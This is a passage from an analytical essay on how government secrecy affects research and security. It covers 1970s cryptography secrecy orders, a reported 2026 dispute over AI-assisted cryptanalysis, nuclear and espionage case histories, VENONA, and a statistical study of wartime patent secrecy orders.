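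Gould's exclusion probably slowed his company, but it may not be why the company lost the race, because several strong groups were competing and Maiman succeeded with ruby, a material that many of his rivals had dismissed. The country still got a laser, because so much of the research was happening outside the classified project.

### How secrecy slows work

Secrecy wastes effort when a team does not know that someone else has already solved its problem. Quist lists this "needless duplication" among the main harms of classification. Repetition has some value in open science, though. In March and April 1939, three groups in three countries measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. They could compare their answers, and the agreement gave everyone more confidence in the number. Two secret teams that repeat each other's work spend as much but cannot compare answers, and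 neither knows that it could move on to something else.

The same episode shows that secrecy may gain little time in a crowded field. Quist thinks that if Germany had hidden the discovery of fission in December 1938, scientists elsewhere would probably have discovered it within months. By the end of 1940, groups in six countries were looking into military uses of uranium. But with a war on and the stakes so high, he believes American physicists probably helped their country when they voluntarily stopped publishing on fission in 1940.

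Secrecy also cuts off exchange between fields. In many open laboratories, a few well-connected scientists, whom researchers call technological gatekeepers, follow outside work and pass it on to colleagues. Quist writes that classified laboratories rely more on written reports, and that the need-to-know rule can prevent a scientist from discussing a problem with a gatekeeper in the next group who holds the same clearance. Manley described a related dispute over whether to release the chemistry of plutonium. Some reviewers saw no point, because outsiders had no plutonium to work with. Others answered that plutonium is one element among many, and that an outsider might combine the facts about it with other knowledge in a way that helped the project too.

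Seitz's task force worried about the loss of critical readers, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much that loss could matter. Suppose each competent reader of a report independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing a certain error. Ten cleared readers would catch it with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. For two hundred readers of an open journal, the probability would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Real readers are less independent, since they share training and assumptions, and many open papers have few careful readers. The gain from openness is therefore largest for results that many people want to use.

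Quist cites an American panel that blamed secrecy for duplicated work, the slow spread of ideas and uncorrected errors in Soviet science. This supports the case that secrecy harms science, but Soviet scientists also had to cope with central planning, political interference and poor equipment. They still developed the tokamak and the hydrogen bomb.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

Cryptography is the design of codes and ciphers, and cryptanalysis is breaking them. Governments dominated both for most of the twentieth century. Civilian demand for cryptography grew in the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began sending valuable data between computers.

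Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Researchers discovered it twice in the 1970s. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974 while working for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, which kept their work secret until 1997. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical method that later protected much of the commerce on the internet.

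The British discovery of public-key cryptography had little influence, while the American one started a field of research. This is close to a controlled comparison because the ideas were nearly the same, but the settings differed. GCHQ served governments that already had ways to distribute keys, and computers in the early 1970s were too slow to make the method attractive. Companies that needed to deal with strangers had a much stronger reason to develop it.

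The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to control some of the open research in cryptography. In 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had examined a similar claim in 1975 and found no law to support it. Fred Weingarten, a program director at the foundation, agreed to let the NSA review the technical quality of grant proposals, but he would not reject a proposal for reasons he could not know. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, supplies much of the record.

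In 1978 the NSA had the Patent Office impose secrecy orders on two inventions by people outside the government. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose a patent application and halts the grant of the patent. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. Carl Nicolai and three partners had invented a device to scramble radio conversations.

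Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in print, and middle managers had made the decision without review. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought that in cases of doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security". The current executive order has the opposite rule for cases of doubt. After the publicity, the NSA lifted the Davida order and required a board of senior employees to approve any new one. By 1980 the NSA had seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

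The NSA had two serious reasons for concern. It gathered intelligence by reading foreign messages, and public research could show foreign governments that their codes were weak or give them better ones. Researchers might also publish a principle used in American codes and so help others attack them. An earlier case gave some support to the second concern. In 1935 Congress paid Captain Russell Willson of the Navy $15,000 for a cipher invention that he had given to the Navy instead of patenting. A House committee credited the invention's secrecy with protecting thousands of lives in the First World War. If the NSA did lose sources because of open research, the public would probably never have learned of it.

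In August 1980 the dispute spread to research funding when the National Science Foundation told Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not pay for parts of his proposed research. Inman then telephoned him to explain that the NSA wanted to fund those parts instead. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money, partly because he worried about what would happen if it wanted to classify his results and he refused.

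Congressional investigators disagreed about how much pressure the NSA had applied. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no harassment of scientists and no attempt to block grants, though it thought that vague rules created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". Two years later the House committee concluded that the record left little doubt of the NSA's intentions, and that efforts to restrict public cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". It found no basis for treating private ideas in cryptography as born classified.

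Neither committee measured whether research slowed, and the public field grew quickly in the following decades. Cryptography is therefore mainly a case of a field that stayed open despite pressure to close it. Its growth shows that open research could thrive beside a large secret effort, but not how much the secrecy orders or the funding dispute harmed that research.

### The dispute of December 2026

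The argument returned when AI models became good at cryptanalysis. For a time, the companies that made the models published their findings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had developed with an unusually capable model. Neither affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

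The next findings affected systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to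 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they were restricting access to the research.

According to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had meanwhile gone beyond asking for care over publication and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. By December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also reported progress to the government, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. On December 7, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that all three had.

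Officials were also considering longer-lasting rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

In her Fortune essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026), an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against any slowing of research. She accepted that researchers should take care in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, because defenders need time, but she opposed slowing discovery itself. People trust modern ciphers because experts have publicly tried to break them for decades. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies,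 so a pause at home would not stop an adversary from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health, though her argument does not depend on it.

The government has a serious argument for a pause. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and that the companies police their own security. The companies had not broken the encryption in question, according to VandeHei, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, so a pause might keep the most dangerous method from being developed and then stolen. Delay is also more useful here than it usually is for a scientific fact, because each month lets more organizations replace the weak systems. Replacement does not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded, so a working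 attack would remain harmful for years after everyone had switched.

If the American companies are well ahead, keeping the methods secret may greatly reduce an adversary's chance of having them over the next year. That advantage will shrink as other laboratories catch up. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two of them had already found weaknesses separately. The public warning also helps rivals, because knowing that a weakness exists gives them more reason to look for one. These points favor keeping the methods secret for a limited time while systems change over.

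They do not equally favor a long pause in research. Goldwasser's argument is strongest against the proposed clearances, which could exclude the academic cryptographers who test new standards before the world relies on them. If one of the replacement ciphers has a flaw, the country needs somebody to find the flaw before everyone finishes switching to that cipher. A brief pause that covered only attacks on ciphers already due for replacement would do much less harm. Nobody had published the terms of the reported pause, so outsiders could not tell whether it was that brief and limited.

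The 2026 restrictions are easier to defend than the secrecy orders of 1978. Davida and Nicolai had invented ways to protect information, and the orders would have kept those tools from the public. In 2026 the companies withheld ways to defeat existing protections, while the government told everyone to adopt stronger ones.

### What selected cases can prove

Most of these cases became well known because someone was arguing for openness. Seitz's task force listed fields that had flourished after release but did not look for fields in which release had made little difference. Fusion power may be one, given its slow progress. The task force also left out successful secret projects. Quist notes that the government paid for so much more secret research after the war because secret wartime research had been an outstanding success.

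The timing of release also makes it hard to separate the causes of declassification from its effects, even in a detailed history of one field. Officials are more willing to open a field when the technology is maturing and companies want to use it, which is also when progress would speed up anyway. The rise in reactor research after the mid-1950s could thus be partly a cause of declassification as well as an effect of it.

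Single cases can still refute sweeping claims. Gould's exclusion shows that clearance rules can keep out people a project needs, and the Navy's reactor shows that secret programs can produce technology of great civilian value. Cases can also document harm, as when GCHQ's discovery lay unused while Americans repeated it. They cannot establish the average effect of secrecy. A historian could count the companies and inventions in microwave electronics before and after 1946, but to know how many to credit to openness, they would need to compare the field with a similar one that stayed closed for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

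## Case histories: outside review and the protection of core secrets

Case histories can also help test the claims that secrecy shuts out people who would have caught a mistake and that guarding too many secrets weakens the protection of the most important ones.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Decades later, in his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy affected safety there.

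Army policy confined knowledge of the bomb to Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not know what they were making. The staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way.

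Too much uranium-235 in one place starts a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill everyone nearby. The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily, so less than a tenth of that amount could start a chain reaction in solution.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found large stores of boxes in two adjoining rooms, on either side of the same wall, a hazard Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand", and the colonel gave in after five minutes' thought. The staff then did their own calculations and redesigned the process. Months later the engineers showed him drawings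 of a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve would cause an accident. He pointed to a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. They traced the pipes and found that he had hit on a real flaw.

Feynman told the story from memory and partly for laughs. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not the details of the story. Still, his account of the error is specific and physically sound. It is easy to see how the need-to-know rule let the error go uncorrected, since nobody who had handled or seen the solution knew about slow neutrons.

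A cleared physicist solved the problem by telling other cleared people what they needed to know. This required no declassification, and the Germans learned nothing. The case is therefore good evidence against an overly strict need-to-know rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the government should have classified less.

Feynman's other example comes from Los Alamos, where young soldiers with engineering skills ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. But Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising them, and the group had learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of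 the gain came from the explanation.

### Reviewing the safety of nuclear weapons

In 1990 the American weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading a short-range nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, onto bombers waiting on runways. They also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. When this became public that spring, the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists to investigate. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) wrote in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that an accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. By then the government had temporarily removed the missiles from the waiting bombers.

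The people responsible for the weapons knew of the danger despite the secrecy. Officials had briefed the secretaries of defense and energy in July 1989, and a new safety committee had followed. The Pentagon knew that many older weapons lacked modern features to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation. The committee's panel put independent pressure on officials to act, but it did not discover the problem. It is also unclear how much the publicity sped up the removal of the missiles, since the laboratories had already asked for it.

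John Foster had directed one of the weapons laboratories, and Sidney Drell and Charles Townes had long advised the government, so the three physicists were not outsiders in the ordinary sense. They could examine secret designs while remaining independent of the officials who had approved them. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written a few years later, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons. That judgment carries some weight because the group campaigns against nuclear weapons. But the government would have retired many of those older weapons anyway because the Cold War had ended.

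### Cases in which outsiders could not object

The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 is a better example of a plan that lacked outside review. A publicly available opinion survey by Lloyd Free contradicted the secret plan. Free's colleague Hadley Cantril, whom Moynihan quotes, later wrote that the study had shown any hope of exploiting a powerful opposition to be "completely chimerical". Neither man could tell the planners this before the landing, because officials had not consulted them about an invasion.

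Officials also failed to use the survey, which they already had. Cantril was writing after the invasion had failed, when its flaws were easier to see. A public debate would have revealed the survey's results, but it would also have told Castro when and where to expect a landing. Showing the plan to a few experts on Cuban opinion would have risked much less secrecy. As at Oak Ridge, the useful reviewer was someone officials could have cleared.

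That remedy fails when the secret is official misconduct. In March 2004 an Army general completed a report on the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison, and the Army marked it Secret. Aftergood, in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, called this an apparent direct violation of the rule against using classification to conceal lawbreaking. Here too an insider, the Army's own investigator, had found the abuse, but Congress and the public most needed to see the report because they could hold the Army to account.

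### Dilution as a chain of causes

The Moynihan Commission's claim that less secrecy would mean better protection is easier to test as a chain of causes:

1. Officials classify more information.
2. More people need clearances to do their jobs.
3. Those people take less care, because much of what they guard seems trivial.
4. More secrets get out, including core secrets.

More classified work probably requires more cleared people, but hiring also affects their number. By 2013 more than five million people were eligible for access to classified information, although officials had been making fewer original classification decisions for years. Derivative decisions had risen, but largely because agencies had changed how they counted them.

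The government can also cut clearances without classifying less. POGO's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* attributes the reductions after 2013 largely to Edward Snowden's leaks, a mass shooting by a cleared contractor at the Washington Navy Yard, and faulty background checks. Some of the decline was only in the records, since beSpacific's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2016) attributes most of that year's decrease to the Defense Department's work to improve its data.

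### Does overclassification make people careless?

The evidence that overclassification makes people careless with real secrets comes mainly from insiders' impressions, such as those the Coolidge committee gathered in its 1956 interviews. Nobody has published a comparison of lost documents and unlocked safes between offices that classify a lot of trivia and similar offices that don't. Inspectors could make one, because agencies already record security violations.

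Feynman's talk contains a counterexample. While waiting for a colleague at Los Alamos, he tried to guess the combination of the man's locked filing cabinets. He thought a physicist would use a mathematical constant. Pi failed, but the first digits of e, 27-18-28, opened all the cabinets. Scientists at Los Alamos knew the laboratory held some of the country's most important secrets, but people choose bad combinations because good ones are hard to remember.

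Senior officials have responded to leaks by writing less down. In 1996 senators asked why the president's decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia through Croatia had never been put in writing. According to Moynihan's account, the deputy secretary of state replied that what goes on paper "is more likely to come out in public". His reply shows that a top official did not trust the secrecy system with a sensitive decision, but not that overclassification had caused the leaks he feared. The decision left no written record that anyone could later review.

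### Who betrays secrets

The best data on spies come from a Defense Department research center. Its report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), uses public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. The yearly rates and combined clearance shares below are calculated from Herbig's counts.

| Began spying | Offenders | Per year | Held a Top Secret clearance or higher |
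|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 2.1 | 56 percent |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 7.4 | 42 percent |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 2.6 | 39 percent |

The peak in spying in the 1980s gives the dilution argument some support, since agencies reported more classification in that decade than in the mid-1990s. But when the reported number of derivative decisions later rose steeply, spying did not return to its earlier rate. The Soviet Union, the main buyer of secrets in the 1980s, had also collapsed in 1991. The table includes only people who were caught, so the latest period may look safer than it was.

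The motives for espionage fit the dilution argument poorly. Money was the most common motive in every period, though its share fell from 45 percent in the 1980s to 28 percent after 1990. Divided loyalties came second after 1990, at 22 percent, followed by disgruntlement and the wish to please someone. Herbig does not list contempt for a system that classifies trivia among the main motives.

The cases of John Walker and Ana Montes also support the argument that trusted insiders, rather than the volume of secrets, explain the great losses. Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with ciphers, spied for 20 years. Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, reported to the Cubans for 17. Both had access to secrets that any sensible system would have kept, and as with Aldrich Ames, classifying fewer routine documents would not have removed that access.

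The number of cleared people still matters, because each one might betray secrets. Of the 67 offenders who began after 1990, 37 held a clearance at the time. If the government had cleared a quarter fewer people, and each cleared person posed the same risk, it might have avoided about 9 of those 37 cases in 26 years. The gain for core secrets would probably have been smaller, because the clearances easiest to cut belong to people who see the least important information. People can also obtain secrets without a clearance. Of the 62 offenders in the whole study who had no clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice who had one.

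### How long nuclear secrets lasted

The most damaging loss of secrets in the 1940s happened before the United States had a large classification system. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes it as a "Sovietized" copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass, had passed the information to the Soviets.

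Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, judge that espionage gave the Soviets the bomb several years sooner and at much lower cost. They also doubt that Stalin would have backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 without the bomb. Two Soviet bomb designers, Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, objected in *Soviet scientists speak out* that such accounts gave their colleagues too little credit, and pointed to Soviet nuclear research before 1941. Both sides can be right, since competent physicists could have built a bomb without spies, but a proven design saved them from testing ideas that might fail. Any estimate of the time saved is a guess, because it depends on how the Soviet program would have gone without espionage.

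The important fact for dilution is that Fuchs, who gave the secret away, worked on the design himself, inside a project that tried hard to limit what each person knew. He did not leak out of habit or carelessness.

The hydrogen bomb was harder to steal. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable two-stage design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviets tested a different design, which they called the "layer cake", in August 1953. They arrived at the two-stage design early in 1954 and tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

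Fuchs's last contact with the American hydrogen bomb program was in 1946, five years before the breakthrough, so he could not have passed on the final design. But he had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on an earlier design that used a version of radiation compression, and he gave the Soviets a detailed account of it. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the account was useless or misleading to them. Teller thought the earlier design was closer to the final one than Bethe did. Wellerstein and Geist suggest that work on the layer cake helped Soviet scientists reach the two-stage design, which would explain how they reached it so quickly.

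The Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov, in *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), says that espionage helped the early theoretical work but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. Others remain suspicious. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russians could have had such a rare insight at the same time, three years after Teller. In a 2009 book, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman alleged that an unnamed spy at Los Alamos had given the Soviets the idea. Historians found their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009).

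If the Soviets discovered the two-stage idea largely on their own, as the better evidence suggests, secrecy kept it from them for about three years. That falls within the Seitz Task Force's range of one to five years. Cutting the number of secrets would not have lengthened the delay, because Soviet physicists were working out the idea themselves.

### VENONA

In 1943 the US Army began trying to read the coded cables that Soviet intelligence officers in America had sent to Moscow. The Soviets encrypted them with one-time pads, sets of random keys that make messages unbreakable if each key is used only once, but they had used some keys twice. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, read a message that revealed spying at Los Alamos. The project, later named VENONA, identified or helped identify many Soviet agents, including Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg.

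William Weisband, a Russian-language translator who worked beside the Venona codebreakers, told the Soviets about the project in 1948. The Americans found this out in 1950. They never prosecuted him for it, and they also chose not to prosecute some suspected atomic spies, because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. The National Security Agency did not begin releasing the decrypted messages until 1995. Moscow therefore knew about the project for decades while the American public, unaware of it, argued bitterly over how many Soviet spies there had been.

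Moynihan went further and concluded that President Truman was never told. His main evidence was an October 1949 FBI memo. According to the memo, an admiral had wanted to share the material with the president, an Army general had objected, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had sided with the Army general. Bradley had said he would personally take responsibility for telling the president if the contents required it.

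Later historians have disputed Moynihan's account. Aftergood found FBI memos showing that in October 1950 the Bureau had sent the White House information from VENONA about Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official. In the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), Michael Warner, the agency's deputy historian, noted that the FBI had sent the information only in "carefully paraphrased form" and that nobody had found the message in the Truman Library. He thought Truman's adviser probably did not pass it on during a week when the Korean War was going badly and gunmen had attacked the president's residence. Truman might also have heard it and ignored it, since he had dismissed earlier accusations against White. Jerrold and Leona Schecter, whose 2002 book is described in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism*, entirely rejected Moynihan's reading of the 1949 memo. The evidence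 supports a weaker claim than Moynihan's. Some of the content reached the White House, probably without its source, and nobody has shown that Truman knew of the codebreaking.

VENONA is a strong example of secrecy that came to do more harm than good. Once the Soviets knew of the project, keeping it from Americans had much less value, though it still had some because Moscow could not be sure which messages the Army had read, and the work continued until 1980. But VENONA does not support the argument that classifying too much makes people careless with important secrets. Its guardians took its secrecy so seriously that they may have kept it from the president, and the person who betrayed it worked beside the codebreakers.

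### Sharing more widely, and the leaks that followed

The 9/11 Commission found that withholding information can be dangerous, as leaking it can. Agencies had information that might have helped stop the attacks of September 11, 2001, but did not put it together. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but nobody asked for it. In other episodes, agencies sent information only through restricted channels or refused to share it when asked. The Commission objected that the need-to-know rule "assumes it is possible to know, in advance, who will need" the information.

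The Commission also wrote that security rules "nurture overclassification", and its chairman, Thomas Kean, told reporters that half the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be secret, according to Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004). But the Commission's examples concern who received information rather than whether it should have been classified, so its main remedy was for agencies to separate facts from sources in their reports, let analysts search one another's databases, and log every request so that investigators could later see who had looked.

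Wider sharing increases the potential loss from a leak. After the attacks, the State Department made many of its cables available on a military network with a very large number of users. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 of them, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports. None of the cables was Top Secret. Three years later Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists files on its surveillance programs, many of them Top Secret. A single theft from a widely shared network can expose a great deal, and Snowden's case shows that a higher marking offers little protection from a cleared person with technical access.

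Herbig treats both cases as leaks rather than classic espionage. Both leakers said that the public ought to know what the government was doing, so they acted because they thought the material mattered, not because they had grown careless with secrets that seemed trivial. This suggests that overclassification can also lead to leaks when hiding too much about policy gives insiders a reason to expose it. The idea is plausible, but two cases cannot show how often this happens.

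### Secrecy that held

About ten thousand people worked for Britain's codebreaking center at Bletchley Park and its outstations, and the public did not learn what they had done until the 1970s. Germany went on using ciphers that the Allies could read. A secret can therefore be shared with many cleared people without leaking, at least when they are at war and understand what is at stake. The Allies were also lucky that Japan apparently did not notice a June 1942 Chicago Tribune story implying that the US Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway. However, John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, did pass decoded German messages to the Soviets.

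The president of Lockheed's Skunk Works, the small division that developed its secret aircraft, told the Moynihan Commission in 1995 that the firm had protected its technology without needless costs or restraints on its staff. He had an interest in saying so, but the F-117 stealth fighter is some evidence for his claim. It first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Secrecy worked less well for the U-2 spy plane, which Soviet radar tracked from its first flights over the Soviet Union in 1956.

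These successes fit the advice to put high fences around narrow areas. The codebreakers at Bletchley and the aircraft designers at Lockheed each protected a defined body of information that their adversary could not easily work out alone. But they kept their secrets while their governments classified a great deal else, which is hard to explain if a large volume of trivial secrets seriously weakens protection of the important ones.

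The best-supported link in the dilution argument is that wider access creates more chances for betrayal, as Manning's theft and the spies who held clearances show directly. More secrets probably lead to more cleared people, but the connection is loose because hiring and wars also drive the number of clearances. The claim that trivial secrets make people careless with vital ones still rests on interviews and common sense, and the largest known losses came from people who knew exactly what they were giving away. A government could therefore gain much of the promised protection by limiting who can reach core secrets, even if it declassified nothing. The stronger reasons for classifying less are that secrecy leaves errors uncorrected and prevents some research.

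## Patent secrecy orders as a natural experiment

Patent secrecy orders let researchers compare secret work with similar open work, which the case histories do not. The government imposes the orders on inventions that would otherwise have become public, and later lifts many of them. The best example comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office made more than 11,000 applications secret and then released nearly all of them at once.

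### How secrecy orders work

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for another skilled person to make it, and in return gets a temporary monopoly. A secrecy order suspends both the disclosure and the monopoly. According to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security".

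The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made this wartime power permanent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that patent office staff use a list of sensitive subjects to choose which applications to send to other agencies for review. The current list is secret, but the 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats. A secrecy order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who reveal their work risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. Inventors under an order can appeal or seek compensation, but the House committee that investigated the 1978 cryptography orders called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

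Secrecy orders range from a ban on export alone to a requirement that the inventor treat the application as classified, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 in 2023 and 45 in 2020, according to patent office figures compiled by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the new orders. Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received an average of about 15 a year from 2020 to 2024, but none in 2024.

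### The wartime program

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the Patent Office issued one secrecy order for roughly every 25 patent applications during World War II, compared with about one for every 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. From 1939 to 1945, 45 percent of cryptography applications and 38 percent of radar applications became secret.

Congress authorized the program in July 1940. Patent examiners sent applications that touched on national defense to reviewers from four agencies. One reviewer's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree before the Patent Office lifted one. A reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Like the damage test, these questions leave out the drawbacks of secrecy.

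In August 1945 the Patent Commissioner and the agencies agreed to end the program. A general order released the inventions on November 30, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 were still secret, most of them about nuclear energy. An inventor who had applied in late 1940 might have waited five years, while one who applied in spring 1945 waited months. The length of secrecy therefore depended mainly on the filing date and the end of the war, rather than on a separate judgment about each invention.

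Gross, an economist at Duke University, combined data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979 with the records of the wartime agencies. He identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications, of which 6,353 eventually became patents. He also found about 13,000 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open, which provide a closer comparison than patents nobody thought sensitive. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the general release did not cover them. The secret applications he could not identify are mixed in with the open ones, which probably makes his estimates of the differences between the two groups slightly too small.

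### Effects on later inventions

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting later patents that cited each wartime patent. Examiners, rather than inventors, chose most citations in this period, so a citation shows that someone later invented something closely related, but not that they had read the earlier patent.

Reviewers tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than the average patent of the same class and year, which received 4.6, but this difference doesn't show that secrecy helped.

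To separate the effect of secrecy from the quality of the inventions, Gross compared inventions that were secret for different lengths of time. For each filing year from July 1940 to June 1945, he estimated how much more or less likely secret patents were to be cited by 1979 than patents that reviewers had left open. He compared patents from the same class and filing year and adjusted for grant year, since examiners could not cite a patent before it was published. If secret inventions were better by a constant amount, that advantage would appear in every year's gap and cancel out when he compared the early years with the late ones. Gross attributes the remaining difference to the length of secrecy.

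The middle column below covers patents from all owners. The last column, calculated from Gross's estimates, covers only patents whose owners had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that paid for much of the wartime research.

| Filing year | Extra wait for the grant of secret patents | Gap in the chance of any later citation, secret minus reviewed but open |
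|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

The gap between secret and open patents in the share cited at least once changes by 12.9 percentage points from 1940 to 1945. That is 15 percent of the average, since about 86 percent of the patents in this group were cited at least once. Patents filed in 1945, which were secret only briefly, were more likely to be cited than the open ones, as one would expect of inventions that reviewers thought important. The 1940 patents were less likely to be cited than the open ones, although they had been chosen in the same way.

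For the whole sample, however, the change was only 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, because Gross found no effect among government contractors. A plausible explanation is that the orders isolated contractors less, because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. The difference between contractors and the rest of the sample is statistically significant. Still, an effect found in only one group is weaker evidence than one found in both.

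The method also requires that reviewers kept the same standards throughout the war. If they became more selective, the later secret patents would be better inventions and would earn more citations even if secrecy had no effect. Gross found no sign of this. The share of reviewed applications that became secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which could mean that reviewers became less strict or that examiners stopped sending them weak candidates. Other traits that predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed stable. But Gross notes that decisions may have been more erratic in the program's first months. If reviewers chose some unimportant inventions then, the 1940 patents would earn fewer citations for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

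Gross checked whether the 1940 patents were cited less because of the secrecy orders or because they were simply poor. A firm knows about its own secret inventions, so an order should not stop it from building on them. If the patents were poor, their owners would also have cited them less. Gross found fewer citations from other owners but no effect on citations from the same owner.

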